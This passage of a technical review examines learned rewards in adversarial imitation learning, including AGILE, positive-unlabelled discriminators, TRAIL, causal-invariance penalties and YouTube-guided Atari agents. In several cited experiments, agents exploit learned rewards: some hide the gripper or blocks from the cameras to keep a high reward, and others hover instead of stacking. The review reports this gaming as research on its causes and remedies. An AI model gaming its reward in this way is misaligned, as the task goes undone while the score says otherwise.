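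To fix this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank a batch of the agent's states by D and discard the highest-scoring ones, since those are the most likely to be successes. They call the share they keep the anticipated negative rate, ρ. The best setting was ρ = 25%, which discards the top 75% and happens to suit the agent in the example above.

With this setting, AGILE succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent trained on a hand-written reward reached 99.9% when it was also trained to predict that reward, but without this extra training it learned more slowly than AGILE. When Bahdanau and colleagues kept every state as a negative, the discriminator clearly failed to learn a correct reward, though they give no success rate for those preliminary runs. Values of ρ between 25% and 100% sped up learning at first, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

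The AGILE agent never received the hand-written reward, but that reward was still used to measure success and so helped to show which ρ worked best. AGILE also needed many examples. The best results took more than 100,000 goal states, and 8,000 gave only 60% success.

The second task, arranging blocks into shapes such as lines and circles, had no hand-written reward function. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote a program that generated 100,000 correct arrangements. Code therefore still defined each shape, although people could have supplied the pictures. They trained ten agents and chose the one that earned the most learned reward. This needed no success labels, but it could have selected the agent that best exploited its discriminator. People then judged 200 of the chosen agent's attempts and accepted 58%. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but 24% with eight, where blocks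 of another colour got in the way.

The trained discriminator was also somewhat useful as a frozen reward. When the researchers made red squares immovable, success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%, and further training against the frozen discriminator raised it to 69.3%. The Atari reward models that failed when frozen were tested under harder conditions, because their new agents started from scratch.

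### An error in the sampling rule

The training procedure has to sample N/ρ states to end up with N negatives, where ρ is the share it keeps. Dropping the top quarter means ρ = 0.75, so to keep 128 it should sample 128/0.75, or about 171, and discard 43. To keep 128 at AGILE's best setting of ρ = 0.25, it should sample 512 and discard 384.

The published pseudocode samples N/(1 − ρ) states, then rejects the top 1 − ρ of them. At ρ = 0.25, it would draw 171 states, reject 128 and keep 43, a third of the intended number. The formula would be correct if ρ meant the share discarded, so this is probably an error in the write-up. Anyone who copied the pseudocode would train on three positives for every negative.

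### How much damage the wrong labels do

AGILE's filter removes failures along with successes, so its results don't isolate the effect of the wrong labels. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran a cleaner test in BabyAI, another grid world with written instructions. They compared an ordinary adversarial recognizer with one whose negative examples excluded every episode that the environment's reward marked as a success. The agent never received that reward.

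The table gives success rates with a small and a large set of demonstrations. The last column covers a remedy that does not need the environment's reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Ordinary negatives | Successes removed | Wrong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Pick up an object by location | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
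| Pick up an object by location | 354,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

The wrong labels did most damage when demonstrations were scarce, presumably because a discriminator can memorize a small set more easily.

The remedy is to pair the agent's episode with a different instruction. If the agent is told to go to the yellow key and does so, the same episode almost certainly fails the instruction "go to the red ball". Pairing the two therefore gives a correct negative example, however skilled the agent is. Żołna and colleagues combined this with a second discriminator that learned to tell finished demonstrations from ones cut short.

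In another experiment, the negatives came only from demonstrations paired with the wrong instructions, without the agent's episodes or the second discriminator. With all 250,000 demonstrations of putting one object next to another, success fell to 53.1%, from 94.9% with the ordinary method. The agent appears to have exploited a recognizer that had never been trained on its behaviour. Removing the agent's data therefore gets rid of the false negatives but lets the agent exploit the recognizer, just as it could exploit a frozen classifier.

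A robot that only stacks blocks has no other instruction to swap in. A designer can work around this by training the robot on a family of related tasks, as Żołna and colleagues did for going to a red ball. With the smallest set of demonstrations, their agent succeeded 98.9% of the time, compared with 78.5% for an agent using an ordinary recognizer trained on that task alone.

### Treating the agent's data as unlabelled

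Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, keep all the agent's data but treat it as unlabelled instead of negative. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on known positives and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives. Here the demonstrations are the known successes and the replay buffer is the mix.

The method needs an estimate of η, the share of the mixture that is successful. If the agent's successes look like the demonstrations, then

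p_agent(s) = η · p_demo(s) + (1 − η) · p_fail(s).

Nobody can sample from p_fail directly, but rearranging the equation gives the failures' contribution as the agent's data minus η times the demonstrations. The loss applies the same subtraction:

L = η · A + max(−β, B − η · C).

- A is the average of −log D(s) over demonstrations. It pushes their scores towards 1.
- B is the average of −log(1 − D(s)) over the agent's data. It pushes all of those scores towards 0, including the successes.
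- C is the average of −log(1 − D(s)) over demonstrations. Subtracting η · C cancels the part of B that comes from the agent's successes.
- β is a small allowance for random variation between batches, which Xu and Denil set to 0 in their imitation experiments.

(When Xu and Denil write the loss out in full, they swap the agent and demonstration averages inside the maximum. The version above follows their general formula.)

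The maximum is needed because a flexible network can lower its loss by making the subtracted term large. If it memorizes the demonstrations and scores them 0.999, C is 6.9. With η = 0.5 and B = 0.2, the bracket is −3.25, although it estimates the loss on real failures, which can't be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues showed in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) that deep networks overfit badly this way, and they introduced the maximum. When the bracket falls too low, their algorithm reverses the direction of that part of the update.

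Without the limit, the ideal discriminator for this loss is

D(s) = η · p_demo(s) / p_agent(s),

which, if η is correct, is the probability that a given observation from the agent belongs to a success. Suppose every positive example shows a finished stack and 90% of the agent's frames do too. An ordinary discriminator scores a stack 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.53. With η = 0.9, the corrected one scores it 1, so the reward no longer fades as the agent improves.

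Xu and Denil tested the method on a simulated walking figure and on a Jaco arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack two blocks. The discriminator received only images, while the policy received exact simulator measurements. They ran each method five times per task.

On walking, every method came close to the demonstrator. On lifting, an ordinary discriminator learned nothing without data augmentation and did better with it. The corrected discriminator learned faster still and nearly matched the demonstrator. On stacking, the ordinary discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version beat it by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance.

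Tests on new recordings support the explanation. During the lifting task, the ordinary discriminator accepted fewer and fewer successful demonstrations it had not trained on, while the corrected one kept accepting all of them. Both rejected nearly all recorded failures.

These agents learned without the task reward, but their 50 to 200 demonstrations came from policies that Xu and Denil had trained with a dense, hand-written reward.

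### What happens when the assumed share is wrong

If η is too low, the correction removes too little. In the example where 90% of the agent's frames show a stack, η = 0.5 gives a stack a score of 0.56, hardly better than the ordinary discriminator's 0.53. With η = 0.25, the score is 0.28, which is worse than with no correction.

If η is too high, failures can score well without being penalized. Suppose η is 0.5, but only 30% of the agent's frames show a stack, and those frames score 0.99. The other frames can then score up to 0.73 before the bracket rises above 0 and the loss starts to penalize them. Xu and Denil saw both errors on the lifting task, where a low η led the discriminator to reject everything and a high one led it to accept everything. The best policy came from η = 0.5.

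Kiryo and colleagues had found smaller errors tolerable when they misstated the share by up to 20% on four standard classification datasets, though underestimates generally hurt more than overestimates. On one set of photographs, the 20% overestimate gave the best result. But the true share changes by far more than 20% when a robot goes from almost no successes to mostly successes.

Xu and Denil acknowledge that η should rise during training, but they kept it fixed and searched for a good value on each task: 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. The low value for walking, a task the agent mastered, suggests that η is partly a tuning setting and not a real estimate of success. Searching for η also requires a way to measure how well each agent did.

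The problem is smaller for a fixed set of recordings, because the true share cannot change. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) uses the same kind of loss to find good behaviour in recordings of mixed quality, although someone still has to choose η.

### Protecting false positives

Filtering by score can also remove real failures, because a state can score highly without being a success. In the earlier folded-arm example, the arm lost its high score once its images became negatives, but AGILE's filter could exclude those images. If the folded arm scored higher than anything else and took up 60% of the agent's states, discarding the top 75% would remove every image of it, and the discriminator would never learn that it was a failure. Discarding only the top quarter would leave more than half of those images among the negatives.

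Singh and colleagues handled the same images in the opposite way on the Sawyer arm, by showing the highest-scoring ones to a person.

In GridLU, the discriminator's false-positive rate was 20% to 50% during the first 20 million steps, depending on ρ, but with ρ = 25% its accuracy later peaked at 99.5%. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early errors helped by rewarding the agent for states that were nearly right. However, a robot arm in front of a camera has many more ways to fake a goal than the few available on a grid of 25 cells.

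False positives may also be more harmful than false negatives. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports an experiment that started with an exact reward for following instructions. Removing some of the correct rewards hurt the agents less than adding small false ones. A filter that prevents false negatives by letting exploits through could therefore do more harm than good.

Positive-unlabelled learning is safer here in principle. It subtracts a loss measured on demonstrations, so a folded arm that never appears in them still counts as fully negative, and an ideal discriminator scores it 0. But the correction also raises the score of a block that only looks stacked from the camera's position, because it shares the features of a real stack.

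Xu and Denil also used the method to keep agents from exploiting a learned reward. They trained a reward model on images labelled with the true reward, then trained a separate discriminator to recognize which of the agent's images resembled the labelled ones. The agent received the predicted reward only where the discriminator's score was above 0.5. Without this check, one agent moved its gripper out of view, dropped the banana and kept its high reward, and another hid all the blocks from the cameras. With the check, agents received no reward in such cases, and the lifting agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the labels came from the simulator's hand-written dense reward, so this version protects a learned copy of that reward, and someone still has to write the original.

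## Lifting a block when irrelevant details differ

A discriminator can rely on spurious features even when its labels are correct. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated arm to lift a red cube, first with nothing else on the table and then with a blue and a green block beside it. An ordinary adversarial agent succeeded at the first version but failed the second, even though the arm could have ignored the extra blocks. The paper's method, TRAIL, is meant to prevent this.

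Under the paper's definition, a feature is task-irrelevant if it does not affect the unknown reward that the demonstrator maximizes. For example, the blue block's position is irrelevant to lifting the red cube. The discriminator's training objective does not distinguish between task-relevant and task-irrelevant features.

### Why the problem grows as the agent improves

Suppose an image shows a behaviour b, such as gripping the cube, and an irrelevant detail c, such as the brightness of the background, and the two vary independently. The ideal discriminator's log-odds are then a sum:

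log [D / (1 − D)] = log [p_demo(b) / p_agent(b)] + log [p_demo(c) / p_agent(c)].

Early in training, the agent seldom grips the block, so the first term is large and positive when it does. As the agent comes to behave like the demonstrator, that term shrinks towards 0. The second term stays the same because the agent cannot change the background. Eventually, the discriminator can separate the agent's data from the demonstrator's only by details irrelevant to the task.

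These details can also obscure the behaviour much earlier. TRAIL uses −log(1 − D) as its reward. Suppose the first term is +2 for gripping the cube and −2 for waving at the air. If the backgrounds match, the reward is 2.13 for gripping and 0.13 for waving. If the background adds −7 to each of the agent's frames, the rewards fall to 0.0067 and 0.0001, so the difference the policy learns from is about 300 times smaller. The log-odds reward would preserve the difference in this idealized sum, but a real network that already separates the data by background gains little from learning about gripping. According to *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a perfect discriminator gives the agent a nearly constant reward even under a modified formula.

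Generic regularization limits how complicated or how steep the discriminator's function can be. This makes it harder for the discriminator to memorize individual images, but a consistent difference in brightness or colour is still simple to detect, often simpler than a good grip. A stricter limit may therefore leave the discriminator relying only on that irrelevant difference. Testing on new images would not reveal this, because a discriminator that recognizes the agent by its background can classify every new frame correctly.

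Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalization, which helped slightly, but the agent still failed when the extra blocks were on the table. The tiny discriminator on random features worked better, though still clearly worse than TRAIL.

They also tested perfect separation by replacing the discriminator with an oracle that gives 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every agent frame. With only the cube present, the agent levelled off at about half of TRAIL's score. With the extra blocks, it averaged less than 5 points out of 200.

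### Making the first frames indistinguishable

TRAIL requires the discriminator to do no better than chance on the constraining sets, which contain the first 10 frames of every demonstration and every agent episode, while classifying the rest of the data as well as it can. The arm has hardly moved in those first frames, so any differences there between a demonstration and an agent's attempt probably don't reflect skill.

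Write s_e and s_a for ordinary demonstration and agent frames, and ŝ_e and ŝ_a for frames from the two constraining sets. Training maximizes the sum, over a batch, of

log D(s_e) + log(1 − D(s_a)) − λ · [log D(ŝ_e) + log(1 − D(ŝ_a))] · 1[accuracy ≥ ½].

The first two terms are the usual objective. The bracket applies the same objective to the early frames, and the minus sign reverses it, so training undoes whatever the discriminator has learned about telling the agent's early frames from those in the demonstrations. The last factor is 1 while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly and 0 otherwise. Żołna and colleagues set λ to 1.

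Suppose D is 0.9 on an early demonstration frame and 0.2 on an early agent frame. Both classifications are right, the bracket is −0.33, and subtracting it adds 0.33 to the objective. If both outputs move to 0.5, subtracting the bracket adds 1.39, so training pushes them together. Without the last factor, training would continue past 0.5, because outputs of 0.1 for the demonstration and 0.9 for the agent would add 4.61. The discriminator would then learn to tell the early frames apart with the labels swapped. The last factor prevents this by switching the penalty off first.

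The constraint affects later frames because the same network scores the whole episode. The blue block usually stays where it was, so a feature that identifies a recording by that block's position works equally well in frame 5 and frame 150. Once training has suppressed that feature in frame 5, it will probably have less influence in frame 150 too. Neural networks tend to behave this way but are not guaranteed to. A discriminator could satisfy the constraint by ignoring the background until the gripper closes and using it from then on.

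Żołna and colleagues also tried building constraining sets from episodes in which the demonstrator's and the agent's arms moved at random, instead of early frames, and found a negligible difference in performance. They preferred early frames because these need no extra recordings.

### Restarting the episode soon after success

The constraint does not deal with mislabelled successes, so TRAIL also restarts the agent's episode once the discriminator's score has exceeded the episode's median score so far for 10 steps in a row. This keeps most of those successes out of the agent's data. In the block-stacking experiment, Reed and colleagues instead ended episodes whose score had fallen too low.

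Suppose an agent lifts the cube after 20 steps and holds it. In a full episode of 200 steps, 90% of its frames show a lifted cube. If its frames score about 0.2 before the lift and 0.7 afterwards, the rule restarts the episode at step 30, and only a third of its frames show a lifted cube. Suppose also that half of all demonstration frames show a lifted cube. With full episodes, an ideal discriminator would score frames with a lifted cube 0.36 and all others 0.83. With the shortened episodes, it would score them 0.60 and 0.43, so lifting still increases the reward.

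The rule adapts to the task because it compares the score with its own history instead of a fixed threshold. But it assumes that scores stay fairly level until the agent succeeds. A score that rose steadily from the first frame would trigger a restart after about ten steps, long before the cube left the table.

Żołna and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with two alternatives on the tasks of lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it. Restarting after a fixed number of steps could work very well, but the best number for one task failed on another. Restarting when the true task reward rose worked best, which supports the explanation, but it requires a task reward. The adaptive rule reached human performance on all three tasks, even without the constraint on early frames.

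### Two extra blocks

The experiments used a simulated Jaco arm with one camera and a simulated Sawyer arm with two. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand-held 3D controller. The task reward, used only to measure performance, is 1 for every step in which the task is complete. An evaluation episode lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds on the Sawyer, so the highest possible score is 200.

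The table gives the best average score in the first 12 hours of training on the Sawyer. Both agents used the restart rule. Augmentation here means randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation, randomly cropping and rotating, adding noise, and occasionally leaving out one of the inputs.

| Objects on the table | Augmentation | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
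| Red cube | Yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| Red cube | No | about 115 | about 165 |
| Red cube and two blocks | Yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Red cube and two blocks | No | about 5 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation and the constraint each helped little alone, but together they solved the task. Perhaps augmentation prevents the discriminator from memorizing later frames, which the constraint does not cover directly. A score of 180 means the cube was in the air for all but about 2 seconds of the average episode, which was better than the human operators did. The table reports the best score within a time limit, so it does not show whether an agent got worse afterwards.

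Two more blocks make such a difference because they make each starting layout distinctive. The Sawyer's work area is 35 centimetres square. If a single cube can start anywhere in it, a new starting position has roughly a 64% chance of lying within 2 centimetres of one of the 100 recorded ones. With three blocks, the chance that all of them lie that close to their places in the same recording is about 1 in 10,000. A discriminator that has memorized the 100 recorded layouts can therefore identify almost any agent episode from its first frame.

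To check this, Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from layouts copied out of the demonstrations, so that the recognizer could not use the first frames to tell the two apart. They conclude that memorized starting positions were a major cause of the ordinary agent's failure. TRAIL was the only method that could handle varied layouts during training.

Another test used 25 demonstrations that the discriminator had never seen. Without the constraint, the discriminator gave its training demonstrations nearly the maximum score and the new ones about 0.25, although people had performed the same task in both. With the constraint, the average scores were almost identical. The researchers also split the training demonstrations at random into two halves and trained a small classifier on the discriminator's features to predict which half a recording belonged to. Because the split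 was random, only memorized details could help the classifier, and it did better with the unconstrained discriminator's features.

In further tests, the demonstrations showed either a robot with a different gripper colour or an object of a different colour. An ordinary discriminator can immediately identify the agent from such a difference, and the agent trained with it did not learn to lift from demonstrations by the different-looking robot, even with augmentation. TRAIL did learn, though more slowly than when the robots matched.

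Across four manipulation tasks, TRAIL performed as well as the human operators without a task reward. An agent that received the sparse task reward and the same demonstrations solved only lifting. Like the block-stacking agent that used video, TRAIL benefited from a reward that gave useful feedback before the first success.

### What the agent received besides video

TRAIL's discriminator receives single camera frames and no actions, but the policy also received the positions and velocities of the arm's joints and readings from force and torque sensors. More importantly, the training data included the operators' actions. The learning algorithm added steps from the demonstrations, each with the operator's command, to every batch it drew from the replay buffer.

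The oracle test gives some idea of how much these recorded actions help. The oracle gave no reward for any of the agent's own frames, so all reward came from the recorded steps. The agent still reached about half of TRAIL's score with the cube alone, but it failed with the extra blocks, so the recordings could not replace a useful discriminator there. The agent with the sparse task reward had the same recorded actions, so they do not explain TRAIL's lead over it.

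Ordinary video has no commands to add to the buffer, and the paper's main experiments don't show how well the agent would do without the recorded steps.

The claim about task reward is better supported. People supplied the demonstrations, so no policy had to be trained on a reward to produce them, and nobody labelled the agent's attempts. The researchers did use task scores to compare different numbers of early frames on two tasks, but then kept 10 for every task.

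### Keeping only features that stay informative

A designer who does not know where the irrelevant details appear might look for features whose meaning is the same in every setting. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, assume that the training data come from several settings, such as different demonstrators. They add a penalty to the discriminator's loss in each setting e:

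λ · ‖∇_w Lᵉ(w · Φ)‖², evaluated at w = 1.

Φ is the discriminator's output before being squeezed into the range 0 to 1, and w is a dummy multiplier. The gradient measures whether the loss in that setting would fall if the discriminator were slightly more or less confident. The penalty is zero if the same level of confidence works best in every setting.

Suppose bright backgrounds appear in 90% of demonstration frames and 10% of agent frames in the first setting, and in 60% and 40% in the second. A discriminator trained on the pooled data gives a bright frame log-odds of 1.10. The best value would be 2.20 for the first setting alone and 0.41 for the second, so both gradients are nonzero. With λ = 50, the value used in the locomotion experiments, the two penalties add up to about 2.7. Using brightness lowers the combined loss by only about 0.3, so the total is lower when the discriminator almost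 ignores brightness.

The penalty raised the average score in all 16 comparisons with the unpenalized versions, across four simulated locomotion tasks, two imitation methods and two learning algorithms. In one comparison, the four-legged Ant's score rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to its demonstrators' 4,304, but results for the Ant varied by well over 1,000 points between runs. Ovinnikov and Buhmann also report a consistent benefit on a simple navigation task, but their own figures don't support that. When Ho and Ermon's method updated the discriminator twice per round, it did better without the penalty than with it at any of the four strengths.

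These discriminators received exact simulator states, and the extension to images was left for later work. There is also reason to doubt that the method would have solved TRAIL's tasks. If the demonstrator's gripper is always red and the agent's always grey, colour separates the data equally well in every setting, so the penalty does not discourage the discriminator from using it. Ovinnikov and Buhmann suggest taking the different settings from a replay buffer that holds data from successive policies. Across those policies, the useful feature, gripping the cube, is unstable because it becomes less informative as the agent learns to do it.

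The approach fits better when the demonstrators differ. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) describes a grid world where three groups of demonstrators reach the same corner, each by a different path, with most demonstrators taking one of the three. Pooling the recordings made the learned reward favour the popular path for its own sake. With the penalty, the reward reflected all the paths.

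They then tested whether a learned reward would still work after the physics changed. They froze the reward, altered the simulated robots' masses, joint limits, control ranges or ground friction, and trained new policies from scratch. When they varied how much the masses changed, the penalized rewards gave better results on three of five robots and no worse on the other two. But they reported results for the three best penalty strengths for each robot, and picking those requires the true reward.

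Both papers also argue that leaving out actions can itself create spurious correlations, because differences between settings can affect the score through the missing action. Orsini and colleagues compared discriminators with and without actions but did not look for this effect.

### Moving backgrounds and mismatched limits

Early frames can reveal an irrelevant detail that stays in place, such as a block, better than one that moves, such as people walking past a window. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to TRAIL and other methods in *SeMAIL*, and they tested agents with video playing in the background. Their system learns one model to predict the changes in the scene that depend on the agent's actions and another to predict the changes that happen regardless. The two models must jointly reconstruct each image, but the discriminator receives only the action-dependent part.

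Wan and colleagues report performance close to the demonstrator's on various control tasks, including some where the demonstrations had different backgrounds. Their method treats whatever the agent can influence as relevant. This suits a walking figure in front of a film, because the figure can't affect the film. On a crowded table, though, the arm can knock the blue block aside, so the method may treat the block as relevant. The models also train on the demonstrator's actions, so video alone isn't enough for this remedy either.

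Giammarino and colleagues also ran DisentanGAIL on their changed-lighting test. This earlier method, which limits how much the discriminator's features reveal about where an image came from, scored 28, compared with 895 for their method with a contrastive loss. DisentanGAIL's aim is close to TRAIL's, so the result suggests that this sort of constraint can fail on a new kind of mismatch, although the test did not include TRAIL itself.

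A possible case without images comes from *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026), which trained agents for a tabletop game where each player moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. The demonstrator's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the adversarial agent could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator received actions as input, so it could have distinguished the agent from the demonstrator by the size of the command alone.

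When Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator correctly scored pegs near the ball higher, but its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. The agent learned to drift passively towards the centre. They do not attribute this to the command sizes, because the experiment did not isolate them. The discriminator's training accuracy of only 55% to 60% also counts against that explanation, since command size should have separated nearly all the data. However, they froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on agent data passed 75%, which may have kept it from using the difference fully. Giving both players the same speed limit would settle whether command size was responsible.

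### When early frames stop being a safe choice

Żołna and colleagues' claim that a constraining set always helps, even if it captures only some of the irrelevant details, holds only if the set contains nothing relevant. In their tests, any number of early frames from 1 to 20 worked, and performance gradually declined beyond 20. Both tasks used the Jaco arm, which records 20 frames per second, so the decline began after one second. By then the arm may already be reaching for the object, and the constraint discourages the discriminator from rewarding a good reach.

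The safe period therefore depends on the task and the agent's speed. The best lifting agent needed about 20 steps to raise the cube, so the first 10 frames covered about half of its approach. PAKT's robot, which starts with the part already in its gripper, could do much of its work in 10 frames. In a balancing task, the first frame may already show success.

A task that ends where it began, such as opening a drawer and closing it again, poses an even bigger problem. A discriminator that cannot distinguish early demonstration frames from early agent frames will have trouble rewarding the closed drawer at the end. The same problem arises for a policy that learns to undo a task so that the robot can practise again, because its goal is the starting position.

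Some irrelevant differences also appear only after the first second. An operator may hesitate before each grasp, a shadow may fall across the table when the arm is raised, or the sun may move during a long recording session. The early frames don't show these differences, so the constraint doesn't prevent the discriminator from using them.

VICE's examples are photographs of finished tasks, so they include no early frames. A designer could instead photograph the unfinished scene under the same conditions. When the start of a task is unsuitable, frames from a randomly moving robot are another option, provided that random movement seldom completes the task.

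## Reaching the goal when the agent rarely finds it by chance

Even a recognizer that ignored the background, labeled every success correctly and never mistook a rolled block for a stack would give a sparse reward, because every attempt scores zero until the first success. An operator steers Johannsmeier and Narang's robot past this stage. Reed and colleagues' block-stacking agent had a second discriminator to guide it, and a rule for ending hopeless attempts early that worked as a curriculum.

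Without help of this kind, an agent may never reach the goal by chance. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) ran a random policy for 600,000 episodes on each of three simulated robot tasks: putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and pushing a peg into a hole. It never succeeded, so even a perfect recognizer would have output zero for all 75 million steps of each task. A policy that succeeded once in 200,000 episodes on average would have had a 95% chance of at least one success in 600,000.

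### Learning Atari games from YouTube

Some old video games are also hard because the agent rarely reaches a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge, the character must cross rooms full of ladders, enemies and locked doors, and the first points come after about 100 steps. With 18 possible actions per step, there are 18¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length, a number with 126 digits.

In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) guided an agent through three such games with videos of people playing them. The videos don't record which buttons the players pressed, and they differ from the agent's screen in colour, resolution and proportions. Some also have text or pictures laid over the game. Players do different things at different times, so nobody can match their videos frame by frame.

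The first step is to train a network that gives the same moment of the game similar features in every video. Aytar and colleagues trained it on two guessing tasks:

- Given two frames from one video, guess how far apart they are. The choices are 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 and 21–200 frames.
- Given a frame and a snippet of sound from the same video, guess how far apart those are.

The character's position helps with the first task because it changes as the game goes on, but a colour tint doesn't, because both frames have it. The second task favours visual features that capture events that make a noise, such as picking up a key. The agent's copy of the game has no sound, so the soundtrack is used only to train the visual features.

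To check the alignment, the researchers took a frame from one video, found the closest frame in a second video, and then found the closest frame to that one in the first video. The original frame passed if this last frame was within one frame of it. With the learned features, 44.2% of frames passed, compared with 30.5% using raw pixels. On a stricter version with three videos, the figures were 27.5% and 8.4%. The test let the researchers choose between networks without using the game's score.

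They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along a single video. The agent earns a reward of 0.5 when the similarity between its screen and a checkpoint exceeds 0.5, and only the next two checkpoints count. A ten-minute video of 9,000 frames has about 560 checkpoints, or roughly one per second of play, so the agent has to discover only the next second or two of the route to earn a reward.

The table gives average scores over 200 games for the best policy in each case.

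| Game | Best earlier result | Average human | Video reward only | Video and game reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,660 | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall | 57 | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 42,457 | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

With the game's reward alone, the same learning algorithm scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall and found only the first two rewards in Private Eye. With the video alone, it beat the average human in all three. Adding the game's reward raised the score by 56% in Montezuma's Revenge and 40% in Pitfall. It made almost no difference in Private Eye, where the players in the videos had scored about 101,600 points, leaving little room for improvement.

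### What following one video gives and costs

Aytar and colleagues trained the network before the agent started and never showed it the agent's frames, so this reward is not adversarial. Frozen rewards have done badly in other work, including Ibarz and colleagues' reward models in two of these games.

The checkpoints probably worked better because each one gives a reward only once, and only in order. A screen that wrongly matches a checkpoint adds at most 0.5, and only when that checkpoint is next. The agent can't collect more reward by going back and forth over the same stretch, or by staying at that screen, as it could with a classifier that rewards it at every step.

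The researchers also tried an adversarial method designed for demonstrations that look different from the agent's view. They could not make progress with it on such long videos, but they report no scores, so it is hard to tell how much they tuned it.

The main drawback is that the agent learns one player's route. Agents that followed three different videos of Montezuma's Revenge all cleared the first level, but their scores differed. An agent can time its jumps better than the player did, but the video gives it no reason to look for a different route.

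The method also relies on the rooms looking the same every time. If two blocks start in random places on a table, most checkpoints from a single recording will show them in positions that don't match the current attempt. The reward doesn't distinguish success from partial progress either, since the agent gets the same reward for reaching the last checkpoint as for reaching the first.

The method needs very little design for each game. People chose the videos and set each one's crop and start time, but the spacing, threshold and reward were the same in all three games.

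### Why an agent may hover instead of stacking

Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2021) found in *Learning from Guided Play* that a discriminator often doesn't solve the exploration problem by itself, even when it has seen full demonstrations and so also rewards steps along the way. They trained a simulated arm to stack a blue block on a green one with Kostrikov and colleagues' adversarial method, and it failed completely. In a journal version with the same title (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2023), they examined the failure and found that the arm had learned to hover near the green block without ever picking up the blue one.

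They explain this with a five-step toy version of stacking. The demonstrator reaches for the blue block, grasps it, lifts it, moves it over the green block and stays there. A perfect discriminator gives +1 for each move in the demonstration and −1 for any other. An agent can also skip the blue block and go straight to the green one. It then receives −1 for the first move but +1 for each of the four steps it spends hovering there.

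| Behaviour | Total learned reward | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the whole demonstration | +5 | +1 |
| Go straight to the green block and hover | +3 | −1 |

The discriminator ranks the two correctly, but the agent still has to discover the better one. In the example, it goes straight to the green block in its first episode. In the next two, it starts on the blue block but drops it, and receives −1 for several steps as a result. It then estimates a return of 0.49 for going straight to the green block and 0.13 for reaching for the blue one, so it settles on hovering. As it hovers more, it learns less about grasping.

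Ablett and colleagues call this a deceptive reward. In the 2023 experiments, 95% of the demonstration data used to train each discriminator came from the last moment of an episode. This made the discriminator more like a goal recognizer, but the ordinary adversarial agent did badly with or without the change.

### Auxiliary tasks and a scheduler

One remedy is to have the arm practise parts of the job as well as the main task. It learns five auxiliary tasks: opening the gripper, closing it, reaching for the block, lifting it and moving it around. Each task has its own demonstrations, discriminator and policy. For example, the lifting discriminator is trained to distinguish the lifting demonstrations from everything the arm has done, and its log-odds are the reward for the lifting policy.

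During an 18-second episode, a scheduler decides which policy controls the arm:

1. The scheduler picks a task, such as reaching.
2. That task's policy moves the arm for about 2 seconds.
3. The scheduler picks again, and the new policy carries on from wherever the arm and blocks are.
4. All the experience goes into one replay buffer, and every policy learns from all of it.

The stacking policy learns from episodes in which the lifting policy has already picked the block up, so it doesn't have to discover grasping through its own reward. Its value network can then learn that stacking from there yields more reward than hovering. After training, the arm uses only the main policy.

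The 2021 version learned which task to schedule by tracking how much main-task reward followed each choice. The 2023 version chose at random, picking the main task half the time and an auxiliary task otherwise. In half of all episodes, it instead followed a hand-written sequence such as reach, lift, stack, open gripper.

### What the arm learned

The table describes the 2023 experiments. A recorded step is one observation with the demonstrator's action, and there are 20 per second.

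| Main task | What the arm has to do | Recorded steps, all tasks | Practice steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Put the blue block on the green one | 6,000 | 2 million | Matched the demonstrator |
| Unstack-Stack | The same, with the green block starting on top of the blue one | 6,000 | 2 million | Matched the demonstrator |
| Bring | Carry the blue block to a marked zone | 6,000 | 2 million | Slightly below the demonstrator |
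| Insert | Fit the blue block into a slot with under 1 mm to spare | 7,000 | 4 million | Matched the demonstrator |

Ablett and colleagues compared this with the ordinary adversarial agent and with behavioural cloning, and gave each the same total number of recorded steps. Behavioural cloning did as well on Bring, but neither alternative did as well on any other task. The ordinary adversarial agent performed very poorly on all four tasks, although its return on Insert eventually started to rise, so more practice might have helped there.

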